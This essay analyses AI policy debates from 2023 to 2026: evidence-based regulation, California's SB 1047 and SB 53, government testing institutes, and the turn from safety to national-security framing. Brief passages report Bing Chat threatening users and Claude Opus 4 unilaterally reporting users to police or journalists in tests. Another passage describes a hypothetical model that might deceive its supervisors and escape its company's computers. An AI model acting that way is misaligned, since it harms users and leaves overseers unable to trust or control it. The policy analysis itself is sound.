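Critics who demand proof of catastrophic risk in order to get more attention for bias may face the same demand for proof about bias. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford University, who called action against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because he saw no massive evidence of such discrimination.

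Casper and colleagues mainly argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent people from collecting that evidence. Companies have most of the relevant information and choose what to publish. In February 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, so other researchers could not learn from the mistake. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could help an opponent in court.

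They also argue that evidence tends to be skewed toward familiar and easily measured harms. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. A long period without disasters shows that disasters are not common, but it is much weaker evidence about rare failures or about a new system that differs from those already tested.

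"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" compares recent arguments against AI regulation with a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change. The wording is uncomfortably similar. The paper also reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote the call for evidence-based policy had company ties that the article did not disclose, including a vice president at Meta. These are good reasons to check who benefits from delay. But the historical comparison is contentious, because by 1965 researchers had studied large numbers of smokers, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Tobacco companies' misuse of a demand for proof does not show that the demand is unreasonable here.

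Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rules. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, such as by banning the publication of certain models. *Process* regulation governs how they work, such as by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because process rules produce knowledge and usually cost much less.

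The arithmetic supports them under some conditions. Take the measure from the earlier example, which costs $5 billion and would prevent half of a $1,000 billion loss. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 90% chance that *p* is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The measure's expected benefit is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 25, or $2.95 billion, which is less than its cost, so the skeptic should refuse to pay for it. But if a reporting rule could reveal the true *p* in time, the skeptic could adopt the measure only when *p* was 5%, for a net gain of $20 billion. A 10% chance of gaining $20 billion is worth $2 billion, so the skeptic should support any such rule that costs less than that.

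For someone who thinks the two values of *p* equally likely, adopting the measure immediately has an expected net benefit of 12.75 − 5, or $7.75 billion. Waiting for conclusive evidence is worth $10 billion if no harm occurs in the meantime. If a share *w* of the preventable harm occurs before the evidence arrives, waiting is worth only 10 − 12.5*w* billion dollars, so it is the better choice only if *w* is below 18%. Real evidence will rarely be conclusive, which makes waiting even less attractive. Two people who agree about the odds may therefore disagree about waiting if one expects a sudden catastrophe and the other expects gradually increasing harm.

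Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules and other measures that would generate evidence, including government AI institutes, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United States and Britain had adopted only one, a government institute.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their list. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies had already promised to do many of these things, which is less reassuring for a small company that has made no such promise. The second is that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They respond that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. Someone worried about alarmism might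 expect legislators to misread a frightening but unrepresentative incident, but Casper and colleagues do not address that possibility.

The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors had also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, but Casper and colleagues complained that Bommasani's group had not specified what regulators should do about any of these. Much of the disagreement was thus over whether the law should compel companies to produce the evidence both camps wanted.

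### California's attempt to satisfy both sides

In the month he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise California on how to govern generative AI. Rishi Bommasani, who had also helped lead the work on marginal risk, was one of their report's two lead writers. Bengio and Narayanan, who had both commented on the 2023 British discussion paper, were among the outside experts who reviewed a draft.

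Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) kept the demand for evidence in the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, but broadened what counts as evidence. They noted that policymakers in medicine often give priority to randomized trials. They considered the science of AI too immature for that and also accepted historical comparisons, simulations, and tests in which experts deliberately try to make a system fail. On this view, evidence includes well-founded predictions as well as harms that have already occurred. This departs from the argument Lofgren and others had made against SB 1047.

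They were also more restrained than Harris and colleagues. They wrote that without safeguards, powerful AI could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm, but that experts disagreed about the probability. They gave no estimate of their own. They called for targeted measures that balance risks against benefits, and they neither supported nor opposed any particular bill.

Most of their recommendations are process rules, under the motto "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their safety practices and pre-release testing. The law would protect whistleblowers and independent researchers who test models. A reporting system would record accidents and other harms after release, much as regulators do for some other products. Existing agencies might be able to handle many of the problems it revealed. Bommasani and colleagues described such policies as "evidence-generating".

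They accepted thresholds for deciding which companies a rule should cover, including thresholds based on computing power, but called them imperfect. They advised officials to revise the numbers over time and to replace the measure itself if it stopped working.

Skeptics who doubt that catastrophe is likely can accept these proposals, as can people who fear it and see them as a start. The proposals are less help in deciding what to do if the evidence remains ambiguous. A broad definition of evidence lets officials consider a simulation or a historical analogy, but it does not establish how much weight either should get against a trial like Hong and colleagues'. Company disclosures also cover only what companies have looked for, and they are of little use unless officials have the expertise to notice when something important is missing.

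## Whether government is able to manage frontier AI

Mowshowitz called governments being "terrible at regulating things" the best argument against regulating AI. He wrote that interested parties change a carefully drafted rule before it passes, agencies apply it in ways nobody intended, and later officials expand it. Harris and colleagues did not answer this argument, which even people who accept their warning can make. Mowshowitz still thought regulation of this kind was better than doing nothing, but said its supporters had to defend the law they would actually get.

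The objection that government can't manage frontier AI well implies a lower value for *e*, the share of harm prevented, in the decision rule. A measure works only if officials notice the problem, act in time and get companies to comply. Suppose a perfectly run measure would prevent half the harm, but each step succeeds only 70% of the time. Then *e* falls from 50% to about 17%, and the break-even probability in the earlier worked example rises from 1% to 2.9%. A government can raise *e* by becoming more competent, so the strength of the objection depends partly on whether it could do so at a reasonable cost.

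### What officials know and what companies know

In November 2025 Egan, Michaels and Withers called AI risk "a public problem in private hands" in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. They argued that the government is responsible for national security, but most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Pay is one reason. The highest salary for an AI evaluation job in the government's 2025 budget request was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering between $200,000 and $370,000, plus shares, for similar work.

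Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at a free-market think tank, made a narrower version of this argument to a House subcommittee. He said state officials lack both technical expertise and the classified intelligence available to federal officials. He wanted Congress to block state laws on frontier models and leave the models' safety to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing center formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. He added that Congress could give CAISI more authority and money. So even a determined opponent of AI regulation thought the federal government could acquire the necessary knowledge.

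Companies have gaps in their knowledge too. They cannot fully judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the relevant information is secret. Since early 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to assess this risk in its models.

Companies don't always tell the public what they know about their systems. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report publicly on what its systems could do. According to Egan and colleagues, it then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without such a report, published a brief one three weeks later, and took more than a month to provide a fuller safety evaluation. Being more open can hurt a company. Anthropic disclosed that in tests its Claude Opus 4 model, when encouraged to take initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. The company was criticized,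 although later tests found that several competitors' models sometimes did the same. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government test for weapons risks, because the results might lead to lawsuits or regulation.

Officials can sometimes establish facts that a company has got wrong. In 2023 hackers backed by the Chinese state broke into Microsoft's cloud systems and read US government email. Microsoft published an incorrect explanation that September. The Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from federal agencies and technology companies, investigated and concluded in April 2024 that avoidable errors by Microsoft had let the hackers in.

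The board completed only three major investigations, its members worked part-time, and it could not compel companies to give it information. The Microsoft case shows that a government can assemble the expertise to investigate a technology company. It can also easily lose that expertise, as happened when the Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025.

### Rules that take longer to write than models take to change

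Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence*, asked the White House to subject every federal AI rule to a cost-benefit test. One of their questions was whether new developments would quickly make the rule obsolete. They work for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies.

Egan and colleagues want a more active government, but their figures support this worry. A federal regulation typically takes two or three years to go from proposal to implementation. In the 180 days between President Trump's January 2025 order on AI and the action plan it called for, the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. At that rate, it would increase about eightyfold during a two-year rulemaking.

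Some rules become obsolete faster than others, depending on what they require. Ordinary models may soon exceed a fixed test score like the one in the State Department report's example rules. A rule lasts longer if it requires testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons and sending the results to the government, because every new model produces new results. But officials have to interpret those results, which requires the expertise they are said to lack.

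Governments can also prepare for AI emergencies. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommended that officials regularly interview employees of frontier AI companies, write plans for particular emergencies, set triggers for activating those plans, and hold regular drills. This preparation would save time in an emergency, provided that someone kept the plans current. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 went eight years without a substantive revision.

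Preparation also depends on legal authority. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make AI companies report on their work. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and a month later Congress had still not renewed it.

### Agencies that grow and companies that capture them

Opponents of regulation expect a small agency to become a large one. R Street Institute, the think tank where Thierer works, complained to the White House in 2025 that the Biden administration had created the AI Safety Institute without congressional authorization. R Street wanted Congress to ensure that the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), kept its voluntary approach rather than becoming a more aggressive regulator. Chilson and Smith argue that because people use AI in every industry, nearly every agency can find some legal basis for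 regulating it. A company could then face a heavy burden even if each agency required little.

One remedy the R Street Institute proposes is a "learning period moratorium", in which Congress would limit new AI regulations for a fixed time. It cites a 1998 law that temporarily barred state and local governments from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce. Congress made that ban permanent in 2016, which suggests that temporary limits on government can be as hard to remove as the agencies they are meant to restrain.

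Governments do sometimes abolish regulators. In 1978 Congress voted to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes, while the Federal Aviation Administration remained responsible for safety. The federal government has so far been quick to withdraw AI rules. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI after 15 months, ending its reporting requirements. A licensing agency might be harder to abolish, because companies that had already paid for their licenses could want to keep it as a barrier to newcomers.

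This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Another comes from the cost of compliance. Thierer quotes a remark from an interview with Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about how government works, that "paperwork favors the powerful". A safety program costing $2 million a year, for example, would take 0.02% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion and 20% at one earning $10 million. Chilson and Smith make the same argument about lawsuits, which they expect to hurt small companies and open-source developers most.

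A law can avoid much of this by applying only to developers of the largest models. The small company in the example would then pay nothing until it trained such a model. But a narrow law does not address Mowshowitz's worry that large companies will learn to exploit the rules. It may even make this easier, since a handful of companies would deal constantly with one agency, and staff might move between the agency and the companies.

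Because testing is voluntary, CAISI also needs developers' permission to examine their unreleased models. Egan and colleagues write that its success depends on "positive and collaborative relationships" with them. CAISI therefore has a reason to avoid writing harsh reports about their models.

Wasil and colleagues propose to reduce this dependence by placing auditors inside AI companies with privileged access to security information, much as nuclear regulators station resident inspectors at power plants. Auditors who spend years inside a company can become too sympathetic to it, but the company could not end the inspection if it disliked the findings. Egan and colleagues are more cautious and want the White House to plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation fails.

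### Lessons from aircraft and reactors

People who think government can manage AI often point to aviation. In the 1920s, airline leaders asked for federal safety rules because they thought passengers would trust a regulated industry more. Responsibility remained divided among several agencies and the military until Congress created the FAA in 1958. Egan and colleagues credit the unified system with reducing accidents and helping the industry grow.

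They concede that the comparison with aviation is imperfect. An air crash is obvious, and investigators can examine the wreckage and recommend changes to similar aircraft, but after a cyberattack, officials may not know whether AI was involved. Aviation regulators have also learned from many accidents that each harmed a limited number of people, and nobody could responsibly learn to prevent an extinction this way.

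The history of nuclear power is less encouraging. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but after it and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. Egan and colleagues attribute the halt to public fear and conclude that AI needs credible safeguards before an accident destroys public trust.

A critic of regulation could draw the opposite lesson from the same figures. If the whole world had run on nuclear power in 2024, accidents and pollution would have killed an estimated 5,300 people, compared with 4.4 million if it had run on coal. If caution about reactors kept more coal plants open, more people died as a result. The history of these two industries shows that regulators can do a great deal of good or harm, but it doesn't show which they would do with AI.

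### The power to stop a company in an emergency

The licensing agency that Harris and colleagues proposed would also have had the power to halt AI work in an emergency. Mowshowitz wanted the government to have some such power, although he wrote that emergency powers should always make people nervous. Critics had already accused Biden of misusing an emergency power by stretching the Defense Production Act from national defense to the peacetime regulation of private companies, with no urgent need. Biden had used the act only to require reports, and an order to stop work would be much more intrusive.

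Legislators can limit this kind of power by defining in advance when officials may use it, and by compensating companies for unjustified orders, as Harris and colleagues proposed. Those conditions are hard to define. Wasil and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose AI system has made its research ten times faster. Tests suggest that the system will soon be able to deceive the scientists who supervise it and might escape from the company's secure computers. It generally behaves like a helpful assistant, but the testers doubt they could tell if it were planning to deceive them later.

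Officials could not respond in time if the law let them act only after a system had escaped. But if they could act whenever testers were unable to rule out deception by a model, they could shut down almost any company with a very capable model, including one whose executives had offended the president. A short pause that ended unless a court extended it would reduce the damage from a mistaken or malicious order, though the judge would still have to rely on the same ambiguous test results.

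### Whether strict rules drive AI work abroad

Opponents of national rules often cite Europe. Thierer told Congress that Europe's approach had devastated its digital economy. Egan and colleagues report that European organizations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2% in 2024. They also cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that the EU's AI Act could reduce AI's productivity gains by 15%.

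The AI Act took effect only in August 2024, and most of its requirements applied later, so it can explain little of a decline that began in 2021. Older laws, such as the EU's 2018 data protection rules, may have contributed. Higher American salaries, which also draw researchers away from Europe, may have contributed too. The International Monetary Fund's figure is a forecast that nobody has yet been able to check.

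Whether a company can escape a rule by moving depends on what the rule covers. A ban on training large models applies where the computers are, so a developer could try to train its models in another country. Moving quickly would be difficult, because the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power. A rule about models sold in a country applies to every seller, wherever the models were trained.

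In July 2025 major American AI companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires safety evaluations and detailed documentation. Meta refused, and xAI signed only one chapter. Some American companies have limited the new features they offer in Europe. The fear that work will move abroad is therefore a stronger argument against a training ban like the one in the State Department report's example than against a duty to test and disclose.

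### What California and Colorado managed to pass

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. In his veto message, Newsom asked for better evidence and also objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also said that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing.

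In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state's emergency services, and protect whistleblowers. The law applies to developers based on how much computing power they use. Newsom had criticized this kind of threshold the year before, but he accepted it once the duties attached to it were lighter.

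SB 53 avoids several of the objections because it neither requires the officials who administer it to decide whether a model is safe nor gives them power to halt its development. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the law a victory for "sane, reasonable voices". But an incident report prevents harm only if someone who receives it understands it and can act on it, and passing the law did not ensure that the emergency services had such people.

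Egan and colleagues thought parts of SB 53 were sensible but worried that other states would add overlapping laws. Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country. Such counts are a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because they include bills on many other uses of AI and most bills never become law. Complying with two laws that require the same document also takes a company little more work than complying with one.

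Colorado's 2024 AI law supports the critics better. It covers a wide range of organizations that develop or use AI to make important decisions about people. Governor Jared Polis signed it while warning that it would "create a complex compliance regime". Chilson and Smith wrote the following March that no one knew how to implement it, and the legislature later voted to delay it. A state can evidently pass a broad law that it isn't ready to implement. The delay also shows that legislators can reconsider, though by then companies had spent more than a year without knowing what the law would require of them.

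### The testing institutes as a trial of government capacity

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, provide the most direct evidence about whether officials can understand frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American center test their models before release, and both have regularly given the British institute early access. In September 2025 the two companies reported that government testers had helped them find weaknesses in their defenses against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the testers had also helped it improve its security and risk monitoring.

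These reports are good evidence that government specialists can find faults that developers missed. They are weaker evidence about oversight in general, since the companies decided what to publish and had reason to praise officials whose goodwill they wanted. Cooperation was also uneven. Egan and colleagues could not determine how much information Google and xAI were sharing with the US government.

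That same month, CAISI published its own evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It found them more expensive to use than leading American models, easier to manipulate with some kinds of attack, and more likely to repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims. The evaluation was useful, but it did not show whether the center would publish equally unwelcome findings about an American company.

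The center has had little money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress gave it at most $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The British institute was due to receive about $88 million. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to establish the center in law, with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

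Egan and colleagues calculated a budget of $59.2 million, enough for 100 employees at $342,000 each, including overheads, plus $25 million for computing, contracts and travel. If the center divided other budgets in the same proportions, it could employ about 17 people for every $10 million.

| Funding level | Dollars a year | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's limit for 2026 | 10 million | 17 |
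| House committee's bill | 20 million | 34 |
| Proposal by Egan and colleagues | 59.2 million | 100 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 100 million | 169 |

Even the third of these budgets is based on a salary of $190,000, which is close to the federal maximum but below the bottom of OpenAI's range, so the center would depend on people willing to earn less than companies pay.

The center would still be cheap compared with the possible loss. If there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster costing $1,000 billion in the next ten years, the expected loss is $10 billion. Running the center for those ten years at $59.2 million a year would cost about $0.6 billion, so it would pay for itself if it prevented 6% of the expected loss. If the chance is 0.1%, it would have to prevent 59%, which would be hard for an organization that only tests models. A skeptic might still support the center for the evidence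 it produces.

Politics has been a greater problem than technical skill. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story, describes a center with no permanent head that had stopped publishing its research. In April, the government had hired and fired one director within days, and the next resigned after a few months. In August, Congress began asking why the center no longer published its safety reports. Former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

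Some critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money. Chilson and Smith had wanted the institute "depoliticized" and returned to NIST's ordinary structure, but also wanted the White House to control federal AI regulation. The late 2026 arrangement suggests that these aims conflict, because a testing center cannot easily stay out of politics while its staff answer to the president's advisers.

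OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Like the early airlines, OpenAI may benefit from an inspector the public trusts, and it may also expect that inspector to be friendly.

The British institute's larger budget shows that the American shortage was a choice. Skeptics can accept that officials are able to learn and still argue that a safety agency must stay competent through many elections, and that the American center lost its leaders and stopped publishing within three years of its creation. Supporters can reply that Congress never gave the center a secure legal basis or enough money. Neither institute can order a company to delay a release, so nobody has yet seen how well officials would use that power.

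## From safety to national security in official language, 2024 to 2025

The British government dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute in February 2025, and the US Commerce Department did the same with the American institute in June. Officials in both countries continued to describe AI as dangerous, but those in Washington talked less about what AI systems might do on their own and more about how China might use them.

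A year earlier, the language of safety was still common. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements by officials and experts in both countries. Representative Beyer said that Congress could not ignore a threat to all of humanity even if the odds were one in a thousand, because "one in a 1000 happens". Four senators asked congressional committees to work out how likely AGI was and how dangerous it would be. Some Chinese statements expressed just as much concern. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, the default result would be catastrophic, and a national standards committee told companies to be cautious with models that could deceive people or copy themselves.

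Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to be systematic, so their collection doesn't show how common such opinions were. But senior people in both countries could evidently say these things in public, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". Another group of senators was already warning that foreign adversaries, terrorists or less sophisticated criminals might misuse frontier models. By the end of 2024, an official American body had made competition with China the main reason to act.

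### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The commission's twelve members approved the report unanimously.

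The commissioners feared that China's technological progress would weaken American economic and military leadership and "tip the global balance of power". They wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others, so a chipmaker would have to fill the AGI program's order before a bank's.

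The rating system gets its legal force from the Defense Production Act. Biden had used the act to make AI developers report on their work, while the commissioners wanted to use it to speed up that work.

The commissioners' definition of AGI makes it hard to tell what the program would have had to build. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard and fall far short of the second. They also did not mention in the recommendation that the builders might lose control of the system, although Harris and colleagues most wanted to restrict systems better than every human expert.

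The commission's findings support a general concern about China better than they support this remedy. The commissioners judged that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that it and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips. They described Chinese military work on autonomous vehicles, data processing and decision-making, but their key findings on AI do not describe a Chinese program to build AGI. They had received classified briefings, so they may have known more than they published. One of them, Jacob Helberg, was the adviser who had dismissed action against AI discrimination because he saw no massive evidence of it, a standard that the public case for an AGI program would not have met either.

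Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the "first mover". He brought up the space race and the Apollo program. NSCAI, whose mandate was also to maintain the country's advantage in AI, had warned in 2021 that the race for AI was unlike the race to the moon. Comparing AGI to the moon race implies a finish line. Being first to build an atomic bomb gave the United States a temporary lead, since the Soviet Union tested its own four years after the Manhattan Project succeeded. An AGI program is much more valuable if the first country to succeed can stop others from catching up. The commissioners expected early leads in some technologies to bring benefits far into the century, but they didn't explain why AGI would be one of those technologies.

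A year later, none of the nine public key recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) included the program. The commissioners put the other key recommendation, on competition in advanced technology, in a classified annex. In the recommendation on quantum computing, they wrote that they presumed China was racing to build machines that could break encryption and was "likely concealing the location and status of its most advanced efforts".

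China may well be doing this, and a government that waited for proof might act too late. But if officials treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment, they will struggle to find out if they are wrong. The Harris brothers' argument about undetected model theft has the same weakness.

### Vance's speech and the new names

In January 2025 President Trump signed an order declaring that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". On 11 February Vice President JD Vance took this message to an international AI summit in Paris. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that he told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety and criticized excessive regulation. Deseret News (2025) reported that he refused to sign the summit's final statement.

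Vance also warned that hostile foreign adversaries had "weaponized AI software to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. He promised to "block such efforts full stop" and to safeguard American AI (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). Voice of America (2025) noted that he did not name China but seemed to be warning other countries against the cooperation that a Chinese vice premier had offered at the summit.

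Harris and colleagues had used "weaponization" for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, while Vance used it for censorship and surveillance, which harm people differently and require different defenses. For example, testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't show whether a government is using it to monitor dissidents. But both agreed that rivals were stealing American technology.

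Adam Thierer, who had often argued against AI regulation, welcomed Vance's speech. He told Nextgov that earlier summits had been "pessimistic and foreboding" (*Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*, 2025). The contrast with Vance's speech is fair on the technology, but Vance was quite foreboding about authoritarian governments. He also acknowledged that not all concerns about safety "go out the window" (The Daily Signal, 2025).

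Three days after the speech, the British government renamed its institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US Commerce Department also stressed cyberattacks and weapons when it renamed its institute in June. It also assigned the institute to examine foreign AI systems, and the evaluation of DeepSeek's models followed in September.

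The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race". The threat in the title is that another country will win, and the plan proposes fewer regulations, faster permits for data centers and stricter enforcement of export controls on chips. It also calls for the government to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, and to tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Someone worried about misuse in 2023 could have asked for both measures in the name of safety.

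Gladstone AI, which had called for licensing and limits in early 2024, had changed its emphasis by April 2025. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, published that month, the Harris brothers considered how the United States could build superintelligence in a national project without China stealing or sabotaging it. They still discussed the danger of losing control of such a system. In 2024, weak security at the labs had been one of Gladstone's reasons for licensing and restricting the companies, but the brothers now treated it mainly as an obstacle to an American project.

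### How one premise leads to opposite remedies

Those who wanted to license AI developers and those who wanted to fund a race agreed that advanced AI would be a source of great power. They disagreed about which danger was worse and whether acting against one would increase the other.

Suppose that without limits there is a 5% chance that an American developer loses control of an AI system and a 10% chance that China gains a decisive lead. A strict American limit on training lowers the first chance to 3% but, by slowing American companies, raises the second to 14%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the limit does more harm than good, since it removes two percentage points of risk and adds four. It is worthwhile only if losing control is more than twice as bad. Two people who accept these four probabilities can therefore support opposite policies if one considers extinction far worse than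 defeat and the other doesn't expect loss of control to cause extinction.

The result also depends on what China does. If it accepts and keeps the same limit, the chance of a Chinese lead stays at 10%, and the limit reduces the danger however one weighs the two outcomes. This is why Harris and colleagues wanted an international agreement to accompany their domestic rules. The Chinese statements that Wasil and Durgin found suggest there would be somebody to negotiate with, but a scientist's warning about self-improving AI doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything. If China refuses and its developers are as likely to lose control as American ones, an American limit might only mean that the accident happens in China instead.

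The two sides come closest on chips. In 2025 the commissioners wanted the Commerce Department to require tracking technology in advanced chips so that officials could detect smuggling, and Harris and colleagues had also wanted tracking built into chips. The commissioners also proposed replacing a "sell" model with a "rent" model, in which Chinese customers could use the most powerful exportable chips only through the cloud. Cloud companies would have to check customers' identities and report suspicious activity. The Commerce Department would set a computing-power threshold and adjust it as the technology advanced.

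A threshold like this had been one of the most unpopular parts of Harris and colleagues' plan. It attracts less opposition when it applies to foreigners, but more efficient training methods would weaken it in the same way.

### Whether talk of a race lowers safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that framing AI development as a race makes AI more dangerous. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry. They accuse AI companies and some AI safety organizations of using an alleged arms race and "speculative" risks of extinction to get AI adopted by the military under standards that engineers would reject for other equipment.

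Khlaaf and Myers West's model of how to do better is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered formal risk analysis. Starr thought technical experts should estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would harm, and a democratic society should then decide how much of this risk to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life. They point out that the United States developed such limits during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. But Starr's figure applied to civilian power plants, so it doesn't show how careful the weapons program was.

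No government has set an equivalent limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies have therefore decided for themselves what counts as safe, and have changed the meaning of terms borrowed from engineering. In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. AI labs use the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying how unlikely the catastrophe must be or what the model is for.

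Established standards set numerical limits on how often a system may fail. In the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a safety function at the lowest of four levels may fail up to 10% of the time when it is needed, and one at the highest level at most 0.01% of the time. If an army used an AI model to translate intercepted messages and the model got one in 20 dangerously wrong, that failure rate would qualify only for the lowest level. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 0.01% of the time, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, under conditions like actual use. A high score on a general benchmark cannot replace these trials, because the benchmark contains different tasks.

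The worst example cited is from Gaza, where the Israeli military has used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications and used the results to help choose targets, despite evidence that such models are less accurate in Arabic. The military also estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone data, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. In the United States, a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" replaced a Defense Department task force on generative AI and published few details about its tests.

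These cases are good evidence that armed forces have used AI without adequate testing, or at least without publishing the tests, but weak evidence that talk of a race was the cause. Commanders may want faster targeting and companies may want military contracts whether or not anyone mentions China, and Israel's use of AI in Gaza was not part of a race with China. The American task force had reported by December 2024, before Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, though American officials had been talking about an AI race for years by then. Convincing evidence would be a case in which a system failed an established test and an official waived the test because of China, but Khlaaf and Myers West do not report one.

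Their claim about extinction is weaker than their claim about the arms race. Harris and colleagues treated the risk of extinction as a reason to ban the most powerful models, which is the opposite of lowering standards. That risk is a reason to hurry only if one also assumes that a less careful rival will otherwise build the same system first.

Defenders of military AI could also reply that soldiers and analysts make deadly mistakes, so a new system should only have to do better than them. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason to test AI systems more widely. But if a system had passed such tests and killed fewer civilians than human analysts, refusing to use it would be hard to justify.

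Their best argument, which people who fear China can accept, is that the United States could end up weaker against China if it rushes commercial AI models into its weapons and power stations than if it waits. These models give an enemy new ways to attack, such as planting false material in the data that developers use for training. The Navy's chief information officer warned that such models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

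### Whether wording changes what governments do

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that people who describe AI's future as nearly fixed, whether it ends in extinction, abundance or deeper inequality, narrow the range of policies that governments consider. They see this in Trump's January 2025 order, which they read as treating regulation mainly as an obstacle to American supremacy. They also criticize Biden's 2023 order for using a computing-power threshold, which they say rested on the assumption that larger models were more dangerous and left less attention for jobs and other social effects.

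Both readings are plausible, but they are based on finished documents. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and they suggest that researchers interview the people involved. Without interviews, researchers cannot tell from the documents whether an official ignored licensing because of a story about a race, or had always opposed licensing and found the story useful.

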